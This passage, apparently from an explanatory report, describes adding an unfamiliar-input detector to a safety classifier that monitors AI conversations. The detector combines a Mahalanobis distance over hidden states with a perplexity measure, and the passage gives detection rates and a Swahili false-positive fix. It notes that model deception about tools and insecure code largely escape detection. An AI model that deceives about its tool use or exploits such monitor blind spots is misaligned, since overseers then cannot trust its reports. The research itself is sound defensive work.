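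To catch failures that the labels do not cover, an operator can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs. One method that Feng and colleagues tested fits a normal distribution to the hidden states of safe training conversations, with mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and covariance $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$. It then measures how far a new vector $\mathbf{x}$ lies from them, using the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(\mathbf{x})=\sqrt{(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}$$

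This method gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar texts vary little. A second method measures how improbable a language model finds the text. Adding both to the standard Gemma classifier raised average detection of the seven unfamiliar failures from 31% to 39%. Detection of insecure code and of both kinds of deception about tools stayed below 3%.

The distance can also be computed from sentence embeddings, but it may help less. Feng and colleagues got most of their improvement from the hidden state at the last token. When they averaged the hidden states over the conversation, as many sentence encoders do, the distance raised average detection by less than one percentage point.

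Unfamiliar texts are often harmless. With the distance added, the monitor flagged 98.4% of 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili, although the classifier alone flagged none. After the researchers added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the distribution, the rate fell to 7.6%, and average detection on the other test sets stayed the same. The fix may also have made harmful Swahili conversations look familiar, but the researchers did not test any. An operator could send unfamiliar texts to a stronger checker instead of blocking them, and label some for the next round of training.
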